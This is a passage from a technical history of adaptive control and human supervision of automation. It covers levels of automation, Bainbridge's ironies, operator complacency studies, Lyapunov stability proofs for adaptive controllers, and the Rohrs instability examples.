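Once the maximum cooling falls to 50 kilowatts, no valve position can remove all the heat. If the tank holds two tonnes of mostly water, the surplus 10 kilowatts will warm it by about 4 degrees an hour at first, and a hotter reaction usually runs faster. An adaptation law might respond to the growing error by raising the gain further, but this can't open a valve that is already wide open any further.

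A supervisor could instead change the production goal. Cutting the feed by a quarter would reduce the heat to 45 kilowatts, which the jacket can remove with the valve 90 per cent open. The supervisor could also change the controller's structure, leaving the valve wide open and having the controller vary the feed to hold the temperature. A third option is to shut off the feed and have someone clean the jacket. The best choice depends on things the controller doesn't measure, such as how urgently customers need the product and whether a maintenance crew is available.

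Engineers could program any of these responses in advance, and for some faults they should. In nuclear plants, according to Sheridan and Hennessy, electronic systems insert boron rods and inject coolant when something goes badly wrong, while people manage the less threatening failures and the follow-up. People have the advantage when nobody foresaw the situation. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy reported a common belief that people were far better than any computer-based optimal controller in nonroutine circumstances, partly because engineers could not write down the equations or say exactly what a good outcome was.

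### Levels of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the many ways a person and a computer can divide a decision when operating underwater vehicles remotely. Their work led to a widely used ten-level scale. The table paraphrases a later, simplified version that Inagaki reproduces.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
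| 2 | Lists all the possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its program calls for it |
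| 10 | Acts entirely on its own |

The largest change in authority comes between levels 5 and 6, because at level 6 the action goes ahead if the person does nothing, whereas at level 5 it does not. Inagaki places the collision-avoidance system on airliners at level 4, because it issues instructions to climb or descend but cannot move the controls. A system on some combat aircraft works at level 6, warning the pilot of an approaching collision with the ground and taking control if the pilot does not respond. The MH-96's gain changer belonged near the top of the scale, since it changed the gain without the pilot's approval and Adams had no indication when it disarmed his rockets.

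A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system. In the reactor, a computer might adjust the gain at level 10 while a person chooses the production target without help. Inagaki explains that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A committee of the US National Research Council took a similar approach to air traffic control. It favoured high automation for gathering and analysing information but wanted human controllers to make most decisions.

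The scale also leaves out how well the computer does its job and how much time the person has to respond. A ten-second veto period gives an operator real control over a slow reactor but very little over a fast aircraft.

### Five terms that are easy to confuse

The reactor can also illustrate the five terms that Sheridan distinguished in his 2011 paper.

| Term | Example in the reactor |
|---|---|
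| Adaptive control | An algorithm raises the gain as scale weakens the cooling |
| Supervisory control | An operator lowers the production target while a computer continues to work the valve |
| Adaptive automation | A computer takes over the feed pumps while the operator deals with an alarm elsewhere, and later hands them back |
| Level of automation | The computer asks before taking over the pumps, or takes over and then informs the operator |
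| Allocation authority | The operator, or the computer, has the right to decide when the pumps change hands |

A plant can have any combination of these. For instance, it might have an adaptive controller and a supervisor but a fixed division of work between them. A supervisor can also oversee an adaptive controller, as pilots did in later experiments with adaptive autopilots.

Sheridan's paper also defines modes of human supervisory adaptation from the viewpoint of control engineering. An operator who retunes a gain by hand does the same job as an adaptation law. Learning changes the supervisor, who may then respond differently the next time the same fault occurs. An ordinary adaptation law does not learn in this sense, because the equation it uses to update the controller stays the same.

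The paper proposes separate classifications of adaptive automation for direct control and supervisory control. Under direct control, the person works the valve, and a computer can relieve them by taking it over. Under supervisory control, a computer already works the valve, so the tasks left to share are the supervisor's, such as planning and monitoring. These are harder to hand over partway through because much of the work is mental.

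### Who decides when tasks change hands

Designers originally divided the work between people and machines once, and the division stayed fixed. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a list of what each did better, such as improvisation and judgement for people and speed and repetition for machines. *Human automation interaction research* (2013) describes adaptive automation as the replacement for such one-time allocation. In Inagaki's example, a fixed division is impractical in an airliner because pilots usually handle both steering and climb during takeoff, hand one or both over to the automation as the flight becomes steadier, and may take one back for the landing.

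The idea of letting a system make such changes itself grew out of a 1974 project on cockpit automation at the University of Illinois. According to William Rouse, one of its investigators, the team found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose actions that were each reasonable but conflicted.

An adaptive system needs a rule for when to reallocate tasks. Inagaki describes three kinds of trigger. A critical event, such as an incoming missile, is the simplest to use, but the same event may overload one operator and not another. Measurements of the operator, such as heart rate, pupil size or performance, can allow for individual differences, though performance may drop only after the operator has needed help. A model of the operator might predict when help will be needed, but good models are hard to build.

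Researchers disagreed about whether such a trigger should act by itself. Supporters of "human-centred automation", including Charles Billings and David Woods, held that a person must keep the final authority. One practical argument is that a computer can fail, so if it decides who does what, the operator has to monitor those decisions as well as do the original work. But Rouse had pointed out in 1988 that people have the least attention to spare when they most need help. Someone with enough time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it.

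Laboratory experiments have supported both letting people decide when to automate a task and letting the computer decide. Inagaki cites work by Hancock, Arthur and Caird in which people who chose when to automate a tracking task managed their other work more efficiently. Hilburn and colleagues found a slight disadvantage when the computer initiated the change. But Harris and colleagues found that leaving the choice to people could be less beneficial when the workload rose suddenly, and that tired people were less likely to switch on automation that would have helped them.

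Inagaki analysed an engine-failure warning during takeoff. Pilots should normally abort below a critical speed, V1, and continue above it. They have only a second or two to recognise the warning, judge the situation and start to brake. The warning may be false, and the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate. Inagaki assigned probabilities to these errors and losses to their results, then compared the expected loss when the pilot decides with that when the computer decides.

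Far below V1, a short hesitation does little harm and a pilot may recognise a false warning, so the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, hesitation can be disastrous, so the computer should decide if the pilot might be unsure whether the engine has failed. Between these speeds, who should decide depends on the circumstances. Inagaki also considered replacing the words "Engine failure" on the display with "Go" or "Abort", so the pilot would not have to interpret the warning. In an experiment with Takae and Moray, this change alone did not make decisions as accurate as letting authority pass between pilot and computer did.

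The conclusion depends on the assumed probabilities and losses, but it shows that always leaving the decision to the person can be wrong, and so can always leaving it to the computer, even for the same task. The time available seems to matter more than any general principle about authority. The best arrangement also depends on what the designer wants to improve. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the response to a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant, and found that the job was finished soonest at level 6, while the operator's mental load was lowest at level 7.

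Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. People need time to settle into a task before it changes again, so the problem resembles an inner loop and a higher loop acting on the same time scale.

A change of control can also leave the person and the computer with opposite goals. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya, in Japan, accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot wanted to land and pushed the controls to descend, but did not follow the procedure for cancelling the climb. Inagaki explains that the autopilot treated the push as a disturbance and applied more control to cancel it. The pilot then pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed. The autopilot's inner loop was designed to reject disturbances and could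 not distinguish the pilot's deliberate input from a gust of wind.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge thought that automation had made the jobs designers gave supervisors harder. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) dealt mainly with process plants, where operators watched automatic controllers and took over when something went wrong. She wrote that designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them, but designers also make mistakes, and the operators are left with whatever tasks the designers could not automate.

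Taking over from an automatic controller requires manual skill. An experienced operator changes a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. People lose fine control of gain and timing without practice, so a formerly skilled operator who has spent months watching the automation may behave like a badly tuned controller. The operator may also be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from the attempt to correct it. Because people take over mainly when something is wrong, they need more skill than usual at that moment.

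The operator also needs to understand the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way. Operators' long-term knowledge fades too, because people learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

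Bainbridge argued that operators could not be relied on even to watch the controller and call for help. She cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can monitor the controller instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

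Bainbridge's deepest objection was that the human supervisor had been given "an impossible task". A computer often has the job because it can make the decisions faster and better than a person, so the person cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how it can tell which of them to accept.

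That claim is too general, because people can often recognise a bad result without being able to produce a good one. A reactor operator can see that the temperature is too high without calculating the right valve position. But Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller may "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. In the reactor, the temperature would stay normal while the valve crept from 60 to 100 per cent open. A supervisor who watched only the temperature would learn of the problem only after the valve was fully open and the controller could no longer compensate. An adaptive controller would make this worse, because it would also maintain the plant's speed of response, hiding a slowdown that a watchful operator might have noticed.

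Bainbridge suggested several remedies:

- Automatic systems should fail obviously, and should monitor unusual movements as well as the controlled quantity.
- Operators might control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator.
- Where people must check a computer's decisions, it should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient.
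- A plant that is cheap and simple to shut down should shut down automatically.
- If a failure can develop within seconds, the response should be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide that and the costs of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

Simulators can teach general strategies, but they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Bainbridge also observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

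Bainbridge was cautious about having computers step in when people were busy. Chu and Rouse had tested a rule under which the computer took over decisions once one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, or once three were waiting if an autopilot was on. Bainbridge thought people needed to know which tasks the computer was handling. She also cited a report by Sinaiko that people were content to leave work to a computer when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If that pattern is common, it is a problem for both sides of the dispute over authority, since people may take work back just when an adaptive system would relieve them of it.

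In the paper, Bainbridge argues mostly from other people's studies and from experience in industry, and some of the evidence is anecdotal. For example, Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching to manual control. Bainbridge identifies several ways supervision can fail but does not measure how often they occur.

### Missed failures in the laboratory

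Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. Forty people each spent four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulation. They tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

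The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing what the routine had missed. Consistent behavior seems to have been enough to make them complacent, even when the automation was consistently poor.

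When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. This counts against the strongest version of Bainbridge's point about vigilance, at least for sessions of this length. Participants stopped monitoring effectively when they had other work and the automation seemed to be doing the monitoring for them. Other work may keep control room operators alert when they would otherwise get bored, but it may also lead them to neglect the automation.

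According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and beginners become complacent, and simple practice does not seem to overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, where people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or fail to act because the aid gave no warning. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

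Failures in laboratory experiments have to be frequent enough to measure, so the experiments are unlike most real supervision. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* refers to operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year for 40 years would have less than a one per cent chance of seeing such a failure. An operator who never checked the system would almost always face no consequences, so it is hard to call not checking irrational.

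Sheridan's 1984 report expresses the danger as the relative entropy between the truth and a person's expectations. If the supervisor gave probability p to the plant's true state, the error is log₂(1/p) bits. A supervisor who gave a failure a probability of one half is wrong by 1 bit when it happens, and one who gave it one in a thousand is wrong by about 10. If the supervisor considered the failure impossible, the error is infinite. Sheridan noted that no amount of evidence can then change the belief, if the person updates it by the rules of probability. Operators don't reason so strictly, but someone who has ruled out a fault in the automation may well keep looking for one in the instruments.

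Researchers have studied several ways to keep the person involved. Varying the automation's reliability improved detection in the 1993 experiment, but nobody would want to deliberately make a working safety system less reliable. Bainbridge had already warned that operators would stop trusting a computer whose designers made it fail more often. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels, where the person and the computer share a task, as a way to maintain the operator's awareness. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, considered adaptive automation, which might keep the benefits of automation while giving people regular practice. Inagaki reports that a related experiment by the same group found that short cycles of automation had both benefits and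 drawbacks, for manual work as well as for monitoring.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) suggests that it is hard to tell in advance which operators will struggle to resume manual work after automation has been doing it. The study tested people in simulated air traffic control. An earlier experiment by Griffiths and colleagues had found that fatigue and trust affected how quickly people responded when they used highly automated systems. Among people with high trust, each one-unit rise in a person's own trust slowed the response by nearly 10 seconds. The 2025 study found no effect of trust or fatigue.

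It did find that people who were more engaged in the task responded faster and those with a higher workload were less accurate. The workload result runs against a common explanation that automation harms performance by leaving people with too little to do. The failed replication is a practical problem for adaptive automation, because a system that hands work back to people according to their measured state needs a measurement that reliably predicts how well they will do it.

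## Proofs that an adaptive controller can be stable, 1960 to 1980

An algorithm in the higher loop avoids the boredom and loss of skill that affect human supervisors, but it responds only to what its designer gave it to measure. Engineers wanted to know that its adjustments would not make the plant unstable before they let it change a controller. The MIT rule came with no proof of this. By 1980 several groups had proved two main designs stable under stated assumptions. The first, the self-tuning regulator, estimates the plant's parameters and computes a controller from the estimates. The second, model reference adaptive control, adjusts the controller directly until the plant responds like the reference model.

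### Estimating the plant, then designing for it

The self-tuning regulator came from the process industries, where a controller usually has to hold a value steady against random disturbances. On a paper machine, the value might be the paper's weight per square metre. Åström notes in the Lund lecture slides *Adaptive Control* that improvements of 1 per cent can be very valuable in these industries.

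In 1958 Rudolf Kalman proposed that at every sample a computer should estimate the parameters of the plant's equation from the data so far, then apply the controller that would settle fastest if the estimates were correct. General-purpose computers were bulky and expensive, so he turned to a small special-purpose machine, but according to Åström's slides the regulator never worked.

In *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, Åström and Wittenmark (1973) analysed a version that did work. It estimates the parameters by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors. It then applies the controller that would make the output vary as little as possible if the estimates were exact. Treating an estimate as if it were the true value is called certainty equivalence.

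Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, explains the method with a plant that has one parameter to estimate. With numbers filled in, the plant might be

y(t+1) = 0.9y(t) + u(t) + e(t+1) − 0.7e(t)

where y is the deviation from the target and e (in this example only) is a random shock with a variance of 1. The last term means that 70 per cent of each shock reverses at the next sample. The designer leaves this term out and uses the model y(t+1) = ay(t) + u(t) + error. At each sample the regulator estimates a and sets u(t) = −ay(t), which would cancel everything predictable if the model were right.

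A controller that used the true value of a, 0.9, would do worse than no control at all. The output would be e(t+1) − 0.7e(t), with a variance of 1.49, compared with 1.21 for the uncontrolled plant. The best controller, u = −0.2y, leaves only the new shock, with a variance of 1.

Least squares gives a biased estimate here because the missing term is correlated with y(t), but the bias leads to the best controller. Least squares makes the prediction errors uncorrelated with y(t), and when u = −ay the prediction error is the next output. The estimate therefore settles only when successive outputs are uncorrelated, which among stable loops happens only at a = 0.2. Åström and Wittenmark proved a general version of this result, which they called "somewhat surprising".

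Their theorem shows what the controller will be if the estimates converge, but it does not prove that they will. Lennart Ljung, also at Lund, then found that the estimates closely follow the solutions of an ordinary differential equation. He used this result to prove convergence in some cases and to construct examples where the estimates never converge.

Engineers tested adaptive regulators before the theory was complete. The simplest regulator took no more than 30 lines of FORTRAN, and by 1975 Åström could list trials on a paper machine, an ore crusher and a supertanker, among others. The ore crusher was in Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, and the computer that controlled it was 1,400 kilometres away in Lund. The two sites exchanged data every 20 seconds through a home-made modem while people supervised by telephone. The crusher's production rose by 15 per cent, according to Åström's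 slides, and later ship trials cut fuel use by 3 per cent.

### Copying a reference model

Model reference adaptive control can be worked out in full for the motor from the first example, without its hidden factor. The plant is 2/(s + 1), and the designer wants it to respond like the faster reference model 3/(s + 3):

dy/dt = −y + 2u

dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r

The controller has two adjustable parameters, one for the command and one for the measured output:

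u = θr·r + θy·y

Substituting this into the plant's equation gives

dy/dt = (−1 + 2θy)y + 2θr·r

This matches the reference model if −1 + 2θy = −3 and 2θr = 3, so the ideal values are θy = −1 and θr = 1.5. The adaptation laws have to work without these values, because in practice the designer doesn't know the 1 and the 2 in the plant's equation.

Let e = y − y_m again be the tracking error, and write the parameter errors as p = θr − 1.5 and q = θy + 1. Subtracting the reference model's equation from the plant's gives

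de/dt = −3e + 2(pr + qy)

If the parameters were ideal, p and q would be zero and the error e would decay like exp(−3t). The other term is the effect of wrong parameters.

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov had shown in the 1890s how to prove stability without solving a system's equations. The method is to find a quantity that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and never increases. For the motor, a suitable Lyapunov function adds the squared tracking error to the squared parameter errors:

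V = e²/2 + (p² + q²)/γ

where γ is the adaptation rate. Because the ideal values are constant, p and q change at the same rates as θr and θy. The rate of change of V is therefore

dV/dt = −3e² + 2p(er + (1/γ)dθr/dt) + 2q(ey + (1/γ)dθy/dt)

The designer cannot calculate p or q, but can choose adaptation laws that make both brackets zero:

dθr/dt = −γer

dθy/dt = −γey

That leaves dV/dt = −3e². The laws use only signals the controller can measure and contain neither the ideal values nor the plant's parameters.

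Since V never increases, the tracking error and the parameter errors stay within limits set by its starting value. V also cannot fall below zero, so the integral of e² over all time is at most a third of that starting value. This would still allow spikes of error to recur for ever, as long as they became ever briefer. But if the command is bounded, so is everything on the right-hand side of the equation for de/dt, and e cannot change arbitrarily fast. A spike of any given height must then last for some minimum time and reduce V by some minimum amount. Only a finite number of such spikes can occur before V reaches zero, so the error must tend to zero. Barbalat's lemma is the general form of this last step.

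If both parameters and the tracking error start at zero, V starts at 3.25/γ, so the total squared error is at most about 1.08/γ. Faster adaptation lowers this bound, and for the continuous equations the proof sets no upper limit on γ. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that the same calculation leaves extra terms when a computer updates the parameters at intervals. A rigorous proof then usually needs a small enough adaptation rate or a modified law.

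The Lyapunov laws closely resemble the MIT rule, but they multiply the error by r and y themselves, whereas for this plant the MIT rule would first pass r and y through the filter 3/(s + 3).

Butchart and Shackcloth published early work on this approach in 1965, and Parks followed in 1966, but general proofs took well over a decade more. Plants with a higher relative degree were the main difficulty. The relative degree is the highest power of s in the denominator of the transfer function minus the highest power in the numerator. It is 1 for 2/(s + 1), so a change of voltage immediately changes the rate at which the speed rises or falls. When it is 2 or more, the effect takes longer to build up. The present error then depends partly on earlier parameter values, and the cancellation in dV/dt no longer works.

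In 1974 Monopoli proposed adding a correction to the measured error. The controller calculates how much of the error arose because the parameters changed while signals were still passing through the plant. The corrected, or augmented, error depends only on the current parameters, and the correction is zero when the parameters are constant. Feuer and Morse published counterexamples in 1978 that showed stability needed more careful treatment. Egardt, Morse, Narendra and others produced stability proofs in 1979 and 1980.

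Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines did the same in 1980 for discrete-time controllers, including a form of self-tuner. Without noise, no update moves their estimates further from the true values, a property much like that of V. Still, neither design's guarantee of good control required the estimates to reach those values.

### Good tracking with the wrong parameters

Suppose the command to the motor stays constant. Once the speed has settled, dy/dt is zero, and the closed-loop equation gives y = r whenever

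2θr = 1 − 2θy

The ideal pair satisfies this condition, but so do infinitely many others. Any pair on this line gives zero steady error as long as θy is below 0.5, which keeps the loop stable.

| θr | θy | Steady output for a command of 1 | Pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.35 | +0.15 | 1 | −0.7 |

In the last row, the feedback even has the wrong sign. The adaptation laws bring the parameters close to these values if both start at zero, the command stays at 1 and adaptation is slow. The motor's speed stays below the reference model's, so both parameters rise until the error reaches zero, as the proof guarantees. But the motor now responds to a new command more slowly than it would with no feedback. A steady outside push would also shift its speed about four times as much as with the ideal settings, at least until the parameters adapted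 again.

When y equals r, raising θr and lowering θy by the same amount leaves the voltage unchanged, so every pair on the line would have produced the same data. An operator who saw only the speed and the command would still have every reason to think that the controller had learned the plant.

Changing the command reveals the difference, because the motor then lags behind the reference model, and the resulting error makes V fall. Once the error has died away, V measures only how far the parameters are from their ideal values, so they must have moved closer. If the command then stays constant, the parameters stop changing again.

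For the parameters to converge to their true values, the data must go on being informative. Control theorists call this condition persistent excitation. Put the signals that multiply the unknown parameters into a column φ, which here contains r and y. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a time T and a positive number α such that, for every starting time t,

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI, with the integral running from t to t + T

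Here φᵀ is the same list written as a row, I is the identity matrix, and the inequality means that every combination of the signals must have at least a certain amount of energy in every stretch of length T. With a constant command, r and y become equal, so r − y has no energy and the condition fails. With a sine-wave command, y lags behind r and the two are never proportional for long. In his lecture slides, Åström calls a step exciting of order 1 and a sine wave exciting of order 2. A sine wave is therefore enough for the motor's two parameters, but a plant with more unknowns needs a more varied command. A very slow sine wave barely satisfies the definition, since the motor almost keeps up with it, and the parameters then converge slowly.

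Kumar and Praly (1987) showed that, for a class of self-tuning controllers, the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if the command is rich enough for the order of the plant and noise models. The average squared tracking error reaches its minimum whether or not the command is rich enough.

Vernade and colleagues regard tracking without persistent excitation as a notable achievement of adaptive control. For a production manager it is, because disturbing a paper machine to learn more about it spoils paper. But because a controller can track well without such excitation, a long record of good control under steady conditions is weak evidence about what it will do when conditions change.

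Feedback can make the problem worse by tying the controller's action to the output. Åström's slides give the example of a plant y(t) = 0.9y(t−1) + 0.5u(t−1) + noise, under the fixed controller u = −0.2y. The two terms combine into 0.8y(t−1), and the data can determine only this combined coefficient. A plant with coefficients 0.7 and −0.5 would fit equally well, although its input works in the opposite direction. A controller based on this second model would push the real plant the wrong way. In Åström's simulation with this feedback, the estimates did not converge.

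### Actions that both steer and test

If ordinary operation doesn't provide enough information about the plant, a controller can act to obtain more. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced the idea that control has two functions. *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) describes them as "trial actions", which provide knowledge of the plant, and directive actions, which bring it to the required state. One action can serve both functions, but the best action for directing the plant is seldom the best for learning about it.

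In the lecture slides, Åström works through a problem from a 1986 paper written with Helmersson. The plant is y(t+1) = y(t) + bu(t) + e(t+1), where e is again random noise and the controller has to keep y near zero. The controller doesn't know b, but has an estimate m with variance P. If the noise has variance 1, the expected square of the next output is

(y + mu)² + Pu² + 1

Certainty equivalence leaves out the middle term and sets u = −y/m. Including it gives the cautious controller, u = −my/(m² + P), which acts less strongly when the estimate is uncertain. After the action, the variance of the estimate falls to P/(1 + Pu²), so a larger action reduces the variance more. For y = 1, m = 0.5 and P = 1, the choices compare as follows.

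| Choice | Action u | Expected square of next output | Variance of the estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Cautious | −0.4 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Certainty equivalence | −2 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

The cautious action is best if only the next output matters, but it barely reduces the uncertainty in the controller's estimates. The certainty-equivalent action produces a larger expected error in the next output but removes four fifths of the variance. It does so only by accident, because its formula takes no account of learning. A dual controller would weigh the immediate output error expected from each possible action against the value of better estimates over all the remaining steps.

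When b is very uncertain, the cautious controller acts weakly, which gives little information about b, so b remains uncertain. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a set of lectures from DTU Compute, calls this the turn-off phenomenon. If b also drifts, the uncertainty can grow between samples and weaken the action further, so the controller may almost switch itself off just when the plant is changing.

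In principle, Richard Bellman's dynamic programming finds the best dual controller by working backwards from the last step. It has to cover every possible state of knowledge as well as every state of the plant. For the plant above, rescaling reduces the two kinds of state to two numbers in total, and Åström's slides describe a solution on a 128 by 128 grid. With four unknown parameters, there would be four estimates and ten variances and covariances. An equally fine grid would need about 3 × 10²⁹ points to cover them, even without the state of the plant.

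Åström wrote in 1975 that the exact approach required "exorbitant calculations", and the Lund group's work on it had given insight but no working controllers. Wittenmark still considered the optimal problem computationally intractable in *Adaptive dual control* (2002). Practical versions often start with a cautious controller and add a term to the cost function that rewards actions for improving the estimates. According to *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (Matni, Proutiere and colleagues, 2019), other approximations eventually developed into modern reinforcement learning, where a program improves its decisions by trial and error.

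Later mathematical results are fairly favourable to the simpler approach. Matni and colleagues cite a result on certainty equivalence for linear plants with quadratic costs. If the initial estimates are accurate enough, then with high probability the total extra cost of not knowing the plant grows only as the square root of the running time, so the average extra cost per step shrinks towards zero. The condition on the initial estimates matters because, as the table suggests, ignoring uncertainty is most dangerous at the start, when uncertainty is greatest. The classical proofs mostly concerned long-run behaviour, and a guarantee that errors will eventually vanish does not rule out early errors large enough to destroy the plant.

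### What the designer has to know already

The proofs of about 1980 allowed the plant's parameters to be unknown but required other knowledge of the plant. The main requirements were similar for both designs.

| Assumption | In the motor model | How an engineer might check it |
|---|---|---|
| The sign of the gain is known | More voltage means more speed | Wiring diagram, or a small test push |
| The relative degree is known (for a sampled controller, the delay) | 1 | Physics of the plant, or a careful look at the start of its response |
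| The order has a known upper bound | 1 | Physics, experiments and judgement |
| The plant's zeros are stable | It has no zeros | Physics, or a test for unusual responses |
| There is no disturbance | None | Cannot be guaranteed |

The sign determines which way the adaptation laws must adjust the parameters. If someone reversed the motor's wires, a positive command would make it run backwards. The error would be negative, the laws would raise θr, and the motor would run backwards faster. Later theorists found ways to adapt the parameters without knowing the sign in advance.

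Zeros are the values of s that make the numerator of the transfer function zero. A plant with an unstable zero may first respond in the wrong direction, as an aircraft can sink briefly when its tail pushes down to raise the nose. The controller would have to cancel the unstable zero to make such a plant copy an arbitrary reference model, and the control signal would then grow without limit even while the plant's output matched the model's.

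A disturbance also breaks the proof, though less obviously. If an outside influence v adds to dy/dt, the derivative of V becomes −3e² + ev, which is positive whenever e lies between zero and v/3. V can then rise, and it no longer follows that the parameters stay bounded. Some proofs for self-tuners allowed random noise, but only of a kind the designer specified in advance.

A person supplies all this knowledge, usually before the controller is switched on. Åström added a list of practical choices for self-tuners: the number of parameters in the model, their initial values, any values to hold fixed, the sampling rate, and how quickly to discount old data so that the estimates can follow a changing plant. Engineers new to the method learned to make these choices after brief training, and Åström thought them much easier than choosing the coefficients of a complex controller directly. The most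 common mistake was to apply a self-tuner to a control design that would have failed even with known parameters.

Neither adaptation law includes a test of these assumptions. The real motor, with its hidden factor, has order 3 and relative degree 3, not 1. No values of θr and θy can then make the motor match the reference model exactly, so the ideal pair that the proof relies on does not exist.

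## Small disturbances that defeat adaptation, and the repairs, 1981 to the 1990s

Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein, at MIT, found that an adaptive controller with no ideal settings to find could turn a stable loop into an unstable one. Their plant was the motor with its hidden factor. They used the reference model 3/(s + 3) and the Lyapunov adaptation laws, with an adaptation rate γ of 1, and started the controller at θr = 1.14 and θy = −0.65. Had these settings stayed fixed, the motor would have reached 0.99 of any constant command, with a feedback gain of 0.65, far below the limit of 17.

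Rohrs and colleagues then simulated several commands and disturbances. Each disturbance adds to the measured output, as an error in the speed sensor would.

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | Output settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

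None of these signals could have destabilised the loop if the controller had kept its starting settings.

### Growing gain at the critical frequency

At 16.1 radians per second the motor responds half a cycle late, so it behaves as though its wires were reversed. When the command swings at this frequency, the output does not follow it, and the adaptation laws raise θr. The output then swings further the wrong way, which increases the error and makes θr rise faster. The feedback gain also rises.

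Every adaptation law that Rohrs and colleagues examined multiplies the error by a signal, integrates the product, and multiplies the result by the signal again. Suppose the error is a sin ωt and the signal contains c sin ωt. Their product averages ac/2, so after a time t the parameter has changed by about γact/2. Multiplying by the signal again adds (γac²t/2) sin ωt to the voltage, so the adaptation law amplifies the oscillation with a gain that grows in proportion to time. This is harmless at frequencies where the loop opposes the oscillation, but at 16.1 radians per second the loop reinforces it. In the simulation, the motor became violently unstable while the parameters were still at values that would be safe according to a linear analysis.

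The command at 8 radians per second is less dangerous because the controller can find settings that make the real motor match the reference model exactly at that frequency. These are a feedback gain of about 5.1 and θr of about 1.3, which keep the loop well inside its stability limit. No such settings exist at 16.1 radians per second, because the reference model lags by 79 degrees there, while the motor lags by 180 degrees at every stable feedback gain.

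### Drift behind a steady output

The last run in the table shows the other kind of failure most simply. The command is zero, so the reference model's output is zero and the error equals the measured output, z. If k is the feedback gain −θy, the adaptation law becomes

dk/dt = γz²

A square is never negative, so k can only rise. Once the loop has settled, the constant disturbance d leaves a measured output of z = d/(1 + 2k). Raising k makes z smaller but never zero, so k keeps rising. Integrating from the starting gain of 0.65 to the stability limit of 17.03 gives the time to failure:

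t ≈ 7,200/(γd²) seconds

With a disturbance of 3 and an adaptation rate of 1, failure takes about 13 minutes. For most of that time the measured output moves steadily toward zero, so control appears to be improving. A disturbance of 0.3 takes 22 hours to cause failure, and one of 0.03 takes three months. Rohrs and colleagues stated the general rule that the time to failure varies inversely with the square of the disturbance that remains after feedback has reduced it.

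When the command is 2 and the disturbance is a sine wave at 8 radians per second, the parameters drift along the line of settings that give the correct steady speed. If adaptation is slow and the measured output has a ripple of amplitude a, each parameter moves at a rate of about γa²/4, while the average output falls short by only a²/8. A ripple of 0.5 would move the parameters by 0.06 a second and lower the average output from 2 to 1.97. An operator would see a small, steady ripple in the speed until the feedback gain came close to its limit.

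Drift can occur even without unmodelled dynamics. Nguyen constructed a disturbance that causes it in a plant that fits its first-order model exactly. After 5,000 seconds the plant's state had shrunk to about 0.03, while the feedback gain had grown to nearly 190 and was still rising. The exact first-order plant remains stable at such a gain, but a motor with the hidden factor would have become unstable long before.

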